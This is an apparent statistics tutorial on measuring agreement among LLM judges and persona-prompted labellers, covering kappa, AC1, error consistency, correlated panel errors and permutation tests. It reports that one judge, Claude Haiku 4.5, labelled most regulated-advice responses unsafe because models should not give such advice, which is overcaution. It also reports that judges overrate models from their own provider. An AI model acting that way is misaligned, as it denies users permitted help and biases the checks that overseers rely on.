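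A difference in strictness can make a whole panel seem to agree no better than chance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge a chatbot's responses. In one set of 300, users had asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Raw agreement on whether the English responses were safe averaged 74%, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had labeled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

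Across the six languages in the study, Haiku agreed with the other judges on an average of 45% of responses. The published averages imply that the other five judges agreed with one another on about 93%. Alpha counts a difference in yes-rates as disagreement, so one judge with a very different yes-rate can push alpha below zero. The six judges' yes-rates explain the result better than alpha does.

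### Do their underlying scores move together?

Labels discard most of the information in a score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives an example. If one model puts the probability of an answer at 0.49 and another at 0.51, their labels are opposite although the models hardly differ. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, the labels match although one model is nearly undecided and the other nearly certain.

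The remedy is to correlate the scores. Pearson correlation suits scores with a roughly linear relationship, and Spearman's rank correlation suits models that rank the posts similarly but use the scale differently. Neither correlation changes if one model scores every post higher by the same amount, so the average scores should appear alongside the correlation.

When yes is rare, nearly all the probabilities may be close to 0 and a few close to 1. They are then almost yes/no labels, and their Pearson correlation behaves much like phi. Ranking the probabilities or converting them to log-odds spreads out the low values. If a model outputs only labels but they vary between runs, the share of runs that output yes can serve as a rough score. The tetrachoric correlation is a last resort for when only the labels are available.

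### How recent studies of model judges chose

Researchers have given imbalanced labels as a reason both for using kappa and for avoiding it. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. Two people each made 448 judgements, rating 64 responses on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the response validates a delusion. They settled their differences to form a consensus. Three models judged the same responses, and their kappas with the consensus were 0.75 (Gemini), 0.68 (Qwen) and 0.56 (Kimi).

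Reese and colleagues preferred kappa to F1 because they expected mostly no answers and considered kappa robust to imbalance. But imbalance does affect kappa, and when yes answers are rare, kappa is close to F1. They were asking whether a model can stand in for human reviewers. To judge that, a reader would want the yes-rates and the number of unsafe responses each model missed, but the main text does not give them.

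Combining the seven criteria also makes the overall kappa hard to interpret. Suppose two labellers each say yes 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% on another, and their labels are unrelated within each criterion. They agree on 82% of items, and kappa is zero for each criterion. Over both criteria together, their yes-rate is 50% and kappa is 0.64, because both labellers say yes more often on the first criterion. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion avoids this problem. In the psychosis study, the separate kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Agreement was highest on whether the response failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote of the three models had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion, one of the failures the study was designed to catch.

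By contrast, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) left out kappa, which they say collapses when labels are skewed. Their paper, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tests whether model judges favour answers that display citations. Two human annotators first checked that the test material was suitable, and the paper reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1.

| Type of test pair | Pairs | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Label counts |
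|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Should be equivalent** | 200 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.92 | Both annotators said "equivalent" for 183 |
| **Slight difference in quality** | 100 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 | Both preferred the answer without citations for 1 |
| **Moderate difference in quality** | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Both preferred the answer without citations for 91 |

The researchers wanted to know whether most pairs had the intended property. The last column answers that question, and AC1 adds little to the answer. For example, the column shows that both annotators passed 183 of the 200 pairs meant to be equivalent.

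Despite the high coefficients, the annotators gave little evidence that they could recognise pairs that were not equivalent. They agreed on 184 of those 200 pairs, but only one agreement was on an answer other than "equivalent", and they disagreed on the other 16 pairs. If the labels were simply "equivalent" or "not equivalent", kappa would be about 0.1. For the pairs with a moderate difference, kappa would be 1 despite the 91-to-9 imbalance, because every label matched and imbalance lowers kappa only when there are disagreements.

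AC1 causes more trouble when researchers compare groups of items that have different yes-rates. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared four models with human assessors who had judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The assessors had marked 27% of 9,260 query-document pairs as relevant in one collection and 15% of 11,386 in the other. The researchers grouped pairs with similar meanings into clusters and calculated AC1 within each cluster. They treated a range of 0.5 or more in a query's AC1 across clusters as a sign of bias.

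Mohtadi and Demartini chose AC1 because kappa fell to about zero in clusters where nearly all labels were the same. But AC1 also depends on the yes-rate. If a model and an assessor disagree on 30% of the pairs in a cluster, AC1 is 0.40 when half of their labels are "relevant" and 0.60 when 15% are. Some of the variation in AC1 between clusters may therefore come from how many relevant documents each contains. Mohtadi and Demartini wanted to know where the models go wrong. Counting the relevant documents that the model rejected and the irrelevant ones that it accepted in each cluster would answer that directly. They describe the failures this way when they examine individual queries.

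Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, which lets readers see when the statistics conflict. They also had the six models judge whether the chatbot had refused to answer:

| English responses to | Raw agreement on refusal | Alpha | Implied share of "refused" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests for regulated advice or decisions** | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| **Requests involving violence, crime and similar harms** | 95.5% | 0.90 | about 65% |

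Raw agreement is lower in the second row, but that row has many refusals, and the judges mostly identified the same ones. In the first row, only three or four of about 1,800 labels were "refused". A single response that three of the six judges called a refusal would produce an alpha of 0.40. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that when agreement is high but alpha is low, the agreement comes from one label dominating, not from real reliability. They are right, but a low alpha based on so few refusals doesn't show that the judges are unreliable either.

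*AdversaBench*, a test by Khandelwal (2026), has the same difficulty. Three models judged whether a deliberately weak chatbot had failed on difficult prompts, and each judge answered "fail" 90% to 97% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. The article lists 45 prompts, but these percentages match a sample of 30, the number in its pilot.

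The first judge passed one response and the other two passed three each. These seven passes were on seven different prompts, so no two judges passed the same response. Khandelwal attributes the low kappas to skewed labels and does not take them as proof that the judges are independent. This is reasonable, since even unrelated judges with these pass rates would usually share no passes. The 87% agreement is not evidence of reliability either. Testing whether the judges can recognise a good response would require a chatbot that gives more good responses.

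*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls raw agreement minus kappa "kappa deflation" and measures it across many model judges. The difference is 0.04 in Table A and 0.65 in Table C. The study interprets it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell items apart, although the term may suggest that kappa is too low.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

A second model is a poor check on the first if both fail on the same items. Raw agreement can't show whether they do, because accurate models agree mostly on items they both get right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% of yes/no labels.

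If the correct answers are known, each label can be recoded as right or wrong. "Wrong" is then the rare label, so all the earlier difficulties apply here too. Table C could equally describe two models that are each 97% accurate and make 30 mistakes each, 10 of them on the same items.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the kappa of these recoded labels error consistency:

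error consistency = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

The observed value is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected value is *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two accuracies.

For yes/no items, two models are both right or both wrong exactly when their labels match, so the observed value is raw agreement. The statistic differs from ordinary kappa only in its expected value, which is based on accuracies instead of yes-rates, a difference that can completely change the result. Suppose two models label 1,000 posts, half of them harmful, and each model wrongly labels 50 harmful and 50 harmless posts.

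| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Raw agreement | Kappa of the labels | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated mistakes** | 810 | 180 | 10 | 82% | 0.64 | 0 |
| **Mostly shared mistakes** | 860 | 80 | 60 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.56 |

In the second row, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. In the first row, the kappa of 0.64 comes entirely from both models tending to give the correct answer, so it isn't evidence that they are similar in any other way. Agreement on "wrong", calculated the same way as agreement on "yes", is 10% in the first row and 60% in the second.

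Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. In one experiment, ten people and the networks classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50, so its mistakes were much more like ResNet-50's than like people's.

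Error consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Geirhos and colleagues describe the two as separate. Like any kappa, it has a ceiling below 1 when the two labellers' rates differ, and here those rates are their accuracies. In another of their experiments, which used silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. With those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed 0.56. For accuracies of 90% and 20%, the ceiling is 0.05. A low value is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies.

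They also left out Pearson correlation, on the grounds that it does not measure agreement. Using it instead of error consistency would make little difference to the numbers. For yes/no labels, Pearson correlation is called phi, and it equals error consistency when the two accuracies are equal. With accuracies of 75% and 54%, error consistency is 90% of phi.

When models are very accurate, error consistency depends on a handful of mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend measuring it on tasks where accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reports that researchers have often published error consistency values without confidence intervals.

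### When there are several ways to be wrong

In a multiple-choice test, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Error consistency counts this as a match. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form but changes both terms:

- The observed agreement is the probability that the models' answers would match if each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. CAPA averages the result over all questions.
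- The expected agreement is *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)*m*. Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). This assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Kim and colleagues use the simpler measure mentioned earlier: how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err.

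Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and each puts all its probability on the option it chooses. Each model is right on 700 questions. They are both right on 550 and both wrong on 150.

| Same wrong option | Error consistency | CAPA | Agreement when both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 of 150** | 0.29 | 0.17 | 33% |
| **90 of 150** | 0.29 | 0.25 | 60% |
| **150 of 150** | 0.29 | 0.38 | 100% |

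In the middle row, the observed agreement for CAPA is 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64 and the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Error consistency is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on which wrong option the models chose. CAPA is above zero even in the first row because the models are both wrong on 150 questions, compared with the 90 expected for unrelated models.

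With yes/no labels, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, and CAPA without probabilities becomes error consistency. CAPA with probabilities differs from error consistency, but it still doesn't show whether two models' scores are similar. Observed agreement is 0.50 for the nearly identical models with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and slightly higher, at 0.51, for the models with 0.51 and 0.99. This is because two undecided models often give different answers when the answers are sampled from their probabilities.

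Goel and colleagues calculate expected agreement from each model's own accuracy, just as Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own yes-rate. Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates instead. If one model is 20% accurate and another is 80% accurate, they would agree on 32% of yes/no items if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement on 50% of items is therefore more than expected for this pair, but it is the expected amount for two models that are each 50% accurate. This is the second paradox of kappa, in which the same observed agreement can give a higher kappa when the two raters' rates differ. It looks odd for labels but is reasonable when measuring whether models make the same mistakes.

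### What shared mistakes do to judges and panels

Both measures suggest that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

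Such similarity matters when one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own provider. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without access to the correct answers. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between judge and model, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

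Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a panel. Here phi is the right statistic, because the variance of an average depends on the correlations between its parts. If *k* judges have similar error rates and the average phi between their errors is *r*, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average phi of 0.39 for nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that another panel of ten was worth 3.5 independent judges, and that varying the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

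A majority vote may then be no better than its best member. In the psychosis study, the vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, against 0.75 for Gemini alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The study attributes this to shared mistakes, since models that erred on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models on the panel probably lowered the result too, because their votes counted as much as the best model's.

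## Comparing groups of personas

A researcher can use one model as many labellers by describing a different person in each prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between personas that represent a demographic group, a well-known individual, and a specific person whose data the researcher has.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, based 16 personas on the Myers–Briggs personality types. Each prompt named a type, described it, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a text was hate speech. When Qwen2.5-7B labelled about 20,600 tweets, one pair of personas disagreed on 8% of them, and another, ESFP and ENFP, disagreed on 63%. As ESFP, the model favoured yes for every tweet, so the 63% is the share of tweets to which the ENFP persona said no, and kappa for this pair is zero.

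Comparing two personas produces one two-by-two table, so comparing every persona in one group of 100 with every persona in another produces 10,000 tables. The analyst has to decide how to combine them.

### Pairs, majority votes and shares

One option is to calculate kappa for every pair and take the average. Another is to compare the two groups' majority votes on each item. A third is to correlate the two groups' shares of yes labels across items. The three can give very different results for the same labels.

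Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing personas label 1,000 posts, and all the personas in a group have the same yes-rate.

| Posts | Number | Left-wing personas saying yes | Right-wing personas saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearly harmful** | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| **Borderline** | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 900 | 0 | 0 |

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **Average kappa, two personas from the same group** | 0.55 |
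| **Average kappa, one persona from each group** | 0.52 |
| **Kappa of the two majority votes** | 1 |
| **Pearson correlation of the two groups' shares** | 0.95 |

The average over pairs measures how well one persona's labels match another's. Here it is 0.52, but pairs from the same group average only 0.55, so most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than political groups. Without the within-group average, the 0.52 could be mistaken for a political divide.

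The majority votes match on all 1,000 posts, which hides that left-wing personas flag borderline posts twice as often. Majority votes can also exaggerate a difference. If the number of left-wing personas saying yes to each borderline post rose from 49 to 51, the left-wing vote would flip on all 80 of those posts and the kappa of the votes would fall from 1 to 0.31.

The shares keep information that a vote discards. Pearson correlation suits them because they are numbers, and a change from 49 to 51 personas barely affects the correlation. As with scores, the correlation does not reflect a uniform difference in strictness, so the average shares, here 5.0% and 3.4%, should be reported with it.

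Human labellers show the same contrast. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed the labels of 104 people who had judged 350 chatbot conversations safe, unsafe or unsure. A version of Krippendorff's alpha was 0.175 for pairs of one man and one woman, but 0.800 between the men's most common answer and the women's most common answer for each conversation. Alpha was also low for pairs of men (0.187 on average) and pairs of women (0.160), so the low figure for mixed pairs reflects a general tendency for any two people to disagree more than a difference between men and women.

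### Why averaging raises the correlation

When we average many personas, their individual quirks largely cancel, and what they have in common remains. Let *r*₁ be the average phi between two personas in the same group, and *r*₂ the average phi between personas in different groups. If each group has *k* personas with the same yes-rate, then

correlation of shares = *k r*₂ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁).

Averaging leaves the covariance between groups unchanged but reduces the variance of each group's share, so the correlation rises. Suppose phi is 0.30 for every pair of personas, within or across groups. The correlation between the groups' shares is then 0.30 with one persona per group, 0.81 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. Two groups can therefore correlate at 0.98 even when individual personas agree only weakly.

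For very large groups, the correlation approaches *r*₂/*r*₁, which measures how much less personas agree across groups than within them. People studying political differences usually want to know this, but the correlation no longer shows how closely one persona's labels would match another's.

When *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal, this is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how reliable an average will be. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked it using two sets of 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Agreement between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts for the averages.

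Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the averaged data. They know of no equivalent of the Spearman–Brown formula for majority votes on yes/no items. The formula also assumes that the labellers are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five model judges from different companies and therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

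Comparing agreement between groups with agreement between individuals can mislead. In *PersonaHate* (2026), three people each checked 400 hate-speech labels produced by a panel of six model judges. Kappa was 0.727 between the human majority and the panel, but averaged 0.411 between pairs of people. The first figure is for two combined judgements and the second is for two individuals, so the gap doesn't show that the panel agrees with people better than people agree with one another. A fair comparison would set one model against one person, or the panel against a second human majority.

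### Hate-speech labels from 400 personas

Civelli and colleagues studied whether a persona's politics affects how a model moderates content. They took 200,000 short persona descriptions from PersonaHub and had six models answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements and scores the answers on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers chose 100 personas from each of the four quadrants, preferring those far from the centre and close to the quadrant's diagonal.

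The quadrant is based on a model's answers, and the persona description may not mention politics. One of the libertarian-left examples is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Answering habits can also affect the placement. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test's scoring and found that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score as clearly authoritarian.

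Three text models then labelled 10,000 texts as hate speech or not, once for each of their 400 personas. This gives 79,800 pairs of personas per model, 19,800 within quadrants and 60,000 across them.

| | Yes-rate, authoritarian left | Yes-rate, authoritarian right | Yes-rate, libertarian left | Yes-rate, libertarian right | Kappa within quadrants | Kappa across quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
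| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 30.2% | 28.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 28.2% | 29.1% | 32.5% | 28.3% | 0.856 | 0.828 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 34.7% | 31.5% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 0.878 | 0.840 |

Personas agree more within quadrants than across them for all three models, and the gap is widest for the largest model. Civelli and colleagues conclude that personas form coherent ideological clusters, which become more distinct as models grow. But the gap is small when counted in labels. For Llama-3.1-70B, two personas give the same label to about 94% of texts if they share a quadrant and 92% if they don't.

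Much of the gap is also associated with differences in strictness. With Qwen2.5-32B, libertarian-left personas said yes to 32.5% of texts, while personas in the other three quadrants said yes to between 28% and 29%. Kappa between two quadrants is lower than the average kappa within them by about 0.04 for each of the three pairs that include the libertarian left, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the other three.

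Llama-3.1-70B shows a similar pattern for opposite quadrants of the political compass. Authoritarian-right and libertarian-left personas differ by 5 percentage points in their yes-rates, and the kappa between them is 0.797, compared with an average of 0.880 within the two quadrants. Authoritarian-left and libertarian-right personas are just as far apart politically but have almost the same yes-rates, and the kappa between them is 0.862, compared with an average of 0.876 within the two quadrants.

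The most informative comparison is between agreement within groups and agreement across groups, using the same model and items and groups with similar yes-rates. If the yes-rates differ, a gap between the two levels of agreement may only mean that one group is stricter.

### A low kappa with more matching labels

Three other models labelled 458 memes, just under half of them hateful according to the reference labels. Their yes-rates on these memes differ greatly. The last two rows of the table are calculations from the study's tables for two personas from the authoritarian-left quadrant.

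| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes-rate, lowest to highest quadrant** | 3%–6% | 45%–53% | 10%–13% |
| **Kappa within quadrants** | 0.414 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| **Kappa across quadrants** | 0.398 | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| **AC1 within quadrants** | 0.930 | 0.883 | 0.959 |
| **Raw agreement (calculated)** | 96.4% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| **Agreement on yes (calculated)** | 40% | 91% | 90% |

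On kappa, the personas of the 7B model agree far less than those of the 32B model. On AC1, which stays close to raw agreement when yes is rare, they agree more. We can recover raw agreement itself from two figures in the study:

1. For the 7B model, at least one of the 400 personas differed from the others on 30.35% of the memes.
2. On these disputed memes, two authoritarian-left personas disagreed 11.8% of the time.
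3. On all other memes every persona gave the same label, so no pair disagreed.

The overall disagreement is 0.3035 × 0.118, or 3.6%, which leaves a raw agreement of 96.4%. For the 32B model, the same calculation gives a disagreement of 0.6485 × 0.127, or 8.2%, and a raw agreement of 91.8%. The 32B model therefore has lower raw agreement, even though its kappa is more than twice as high.

This happens because the two models label memes yes at very different rates. As an authoritarian-left persona, the 7B model labels about 14 of the 458 memes yes. Two such personas disagree on about 16 memes and both label only 5 or 6 yes. Two corresponding personas of the 32B model disagree on about 38 memes, but each labels about 220 yes, including about 200 that both label yes.

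The study's appendix also lists raw agreement on all memes directly, as 96.5% for the 7B model and 87.4% for the 32B model. The 32B figure is doubtful, because the same part of the appendix lists kappas of 0.63 to 0.70 for that model within quadrants, while the main results give 0.859. Either way, the 7B model has more matching labels.

The published AC1 values support the calculated figures, although they don't follow Gwet's formula. They are almost exactly what we would get by setting chance agreement to one third for every model. With that value, we can work backwards to an average raw agreement within quadrants of 95.3% for the 7B model and 92.2% for the 32B model, which matches the calculation from disputed memes averaged over all four quadrants. Gwet's formula would give an AC1 of about 0.95 for the 7B model and 0.84 for the 32B model, an even wider gap than the published one.

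A low yes-rate doesn't necessarily lower kappa. Idefics3's personas label only 10% to 13% of memes yes, yet their kappa is as high as that of the 32B model. Two authoritarian-left Idefics3 personas each flag about 51 memes, 46 of them the same.

Civelli and colleagues suggest that the 7B model's low kappa reflects the ambiguity of hateful memes or the instability of current vision models. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the other two models had kappas of about 0.86 on the same memes. The 7B model flagged only 5% to 9% of the hateful memes, depending on the quadrant, and its personas often flagged different ones.

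The low kappa doesn't indicate a political divide either, because personas agree with their political allies hardly more than with their opponents. Kappa is 0.414 within quadrants and 0.398 across them. If we treat these kappas as phi, the formula for shares gives a correlation between two quadrants of about 0.95 for the 7B model, 0.97 for the 32B model and 0.98 for Idefics3. Agreement between individual personas differs greatly across the three models, but the correlation between quadrants is nearly the same.

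The share of disputed memes is a poor substitute for any of these statistics. One dissenting persona among 400 makes a meme disputed, so the share grows as researchers add personas. For the 32B model, 65% of memes are disputed, although two personas from the same quadrant disagree on only about 8% of memes.

### When groups disagree about particular targets

The political gap is much wider for posts about politics. Civelli and colleagues had the three text models label 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, using 200 personas from the economic left and 200 from the economic right. All the posts were hateful according to the reference labels. For Llama-3.1-70B, kappa was 0.583 within the two groups and 0.414 between them.

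The yes-rates for each target show what the personas disagree about:

| | Left-wing personas, attacks on liberals | Right-wing personas, attacks on liberals | Left-wing personas, attacks on right-wingers | Right-wing personas, attacks on right-wingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 66% | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 70% | 51% | 63% | 76% |

With the smaller model, left-wing personas say yes more often whichever side the post attacks, so a difference in strictness could explain the gap. With the larger model, each group labels attacks on its own side as hate speech more often than the other group does, which a difference in strictness can't explain. A single kappa for all the posts would not distinguish the two patterns, and a single yes-rate for each group would hide part of the second pattern, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

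Debevc and colleagues tested political personas on hate speech while repeatedly varying the wording of the personas and instructions. They found that the persona mattered only modestly compared with model size and the group the text targeted. Varying the wording is a useful precaution, since two personas may otherwise differ only because of how the researcher phrased them.

### Two studies of the same model

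The same group had published a smaller study with the opposite conclusion before the one with 400 personas. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) used only Idefics3, with 15 personas per quadrant, for a total of 60 personas and 1,770 pairs.

| | Personas | Pairs | Memes | Kappa within quadrants | Kappa across quadrants | Gap |
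|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | 60 | 1,770 | 1,000 | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.012 |
| **October 2025** | 400 | 79,800 | 458 | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.020 |

In February, the researchers concluded that political ideology has minimal impact on hate-speech detection. In October, they called a gap of 0.020 for the same model statistically significant and counted it as evidence of ideological clusters. The two results differ by only 0.008, which could be due to the different prompts and sets of memes. The later study also added a significance test with 45 times as many pairs.

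A statistically significant gap can still be small. In the earlier study, kappas for individual pairs of personas ranged from 0.52 to 0.97, so the choice of persona mattered far more than the choice of quadrant. The February conclusion better describes Idefics3's labels for memes, but it doesn't extend to political posts, where the October study found a wide gap using other models. There was some sign of a gap even in February when the prompts explicitly called personas left-wing or right-wing. Kappa on a second collection of memes then averaged 0.854 within the two groups and 0.807 between them.

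The October study also reports each gap as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the kappas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3 have similar gaps, 0.016 and 0.020, but their *d* values are 0.07 and 0.26. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lower *d* mainly because its kappas vary much more from pair to pair, as we would expect when each kappa depends on only a few yes labels. Comparing the gaps directly, with the yes-rates alongside, is safer.

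### Testing the gap by shuffling personas

Civelli and colleagues tested the gap with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. The test assumes that the values are independent, but the kappas come from pairs of personas, and each persona belongs to 399 pairs. One erratic persona lowers all 399 of its kappas, so the study has far fewer than 79,800 independent observations.

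If the kappas in one quadrant vary only because some personas are more erratic than others, treating the quadrant's 4,950 pairs as independent makes the standard error of the average kappa about ten times too small. Someone comparing the cohesion of two quadrants this way could easily find a significant difference that would disappear with new personas.

This error affects the overall gap less. Because the four quadrants are the same size, an erratic persona lowers average agreement within quadrants and between quadrants equally. But personas also differ in how much better they agree with their own quadrant than with the others, and a test on pairs doesn't account for the resulting uncertainty in the gap.

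Prabhakaran and colleagues faced the same problem with human labellers and used a permutation test, which shuffles people between groups. For personas, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the gap between average kappa within groups and average kappa across groups.
2. Keep every persona's labels as they are, but reassign the personas to groups at random, with the same group sizes as before.
3. Calculate the gap again for these random groups.
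4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times, and count how often the random gap is at least as large as the real one.

If only 1% of shuffles produce a gap as large as the observed one, the *p*-value is about 0.01. An erratic persona stays erratic whichever group the shuffle puts it in, so the random gaps reflect the dependence among pairs. The test takes little compute because the kappas for individual pairs don't change and only the averages need recalculating. It does need enough personas, since two groups of three can be split in only ten ways and the *p*-value therefore can't fall below 0.1.

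Prabhakaran and colleagues summarise each group by dividing agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else. For the 350 conversations, this ratio was 1.07 for men, and shuffled groups often produced ratios at least that high. It was 1.26 for white men, which remained significant after correcting for testing many groups. White men had chosen "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", so the yes-rates help to explain even this result. The ratio becomes unstable when agreement with everyone else is close to zero, so a report should give both agreement values beside it.

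Shuffling can show that the quadrants differ from random groups of personas, but not that politics causes the difference. Personas in one quadrant may also share occupations, interests or a style of description. A researcher could test the effect of politics by keeping each description the same and changing only the political label. The February study partly did this by adding "left" or "right" to its prompts.

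## Sampling, uncertainty and reporting

Table C's kappa of 0.31 depends heavily on the ten posts that both labellers marked yes. Suppose they still disagree on 40 of 1,000 posts but share five yeses more or five fewer:

| Shared yeses | Raw agreement | AC1 | Agreement on yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 96% | 0.96 | 20% | 0.18 |
| **10 (Table C)** | 96% | 0.96 | 33% | 0.31 |
| **15** | 96% | 0.96 | 43% | 0.41 |

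If we drew another 1,000 posts at random from the same source, the number of shared yeses would change by five or more about 15% of the time. The same change in Table A, where half the labels are yes, would leave kappa at 0.92. A kappa based on few yeses should therefore be reported with a confidence interval.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the one we have. For Table C it works as follows:

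1. List the 1,000 posts with both labellers' answers.
2. Draw 1,000 posts at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all. The two labels of a post always stay together.
3. Calculate kappa for the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 kappas and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% confidence interval.

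| | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| **Table B** | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| **Table C** | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.46 |

Raw agreement has the same interval in all three tables, about 95% to 97%. AC1 also has a narrow interval in Table C, from 0.94 to 0.97. We know the share of disagreements precisely, but not how often the labellers flag the same posts.

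*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, shows how wide these intervals can get. A model judged 73 responses, nine of which human raters had marked as sycophantic. It flagged six of the nine and none of the other 64, which gives a kappa of 0.78 with a bootstrap interval from 0.42 to 1.00. Kappa would have been 0.86 if the model had found one more sycophantic response, and 0.69 if it had found one fewer. The upper limit is exactly 1 because about 5% of resamples leave out all three missed responses.

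The bootstrap can't produce a kind of item that the sample lacks. If two labellers share no yeses, no resample will contain a shared yes, so the interval for kappa can't extend above zero. If all their labels match, the interval has no width. A Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, is better in these cases. Table C has 50 posts that at least one labeller flagged. If none of them had been flagged by both, the Wilson interval for the proportion flagged by both would run from 0% to 7%.

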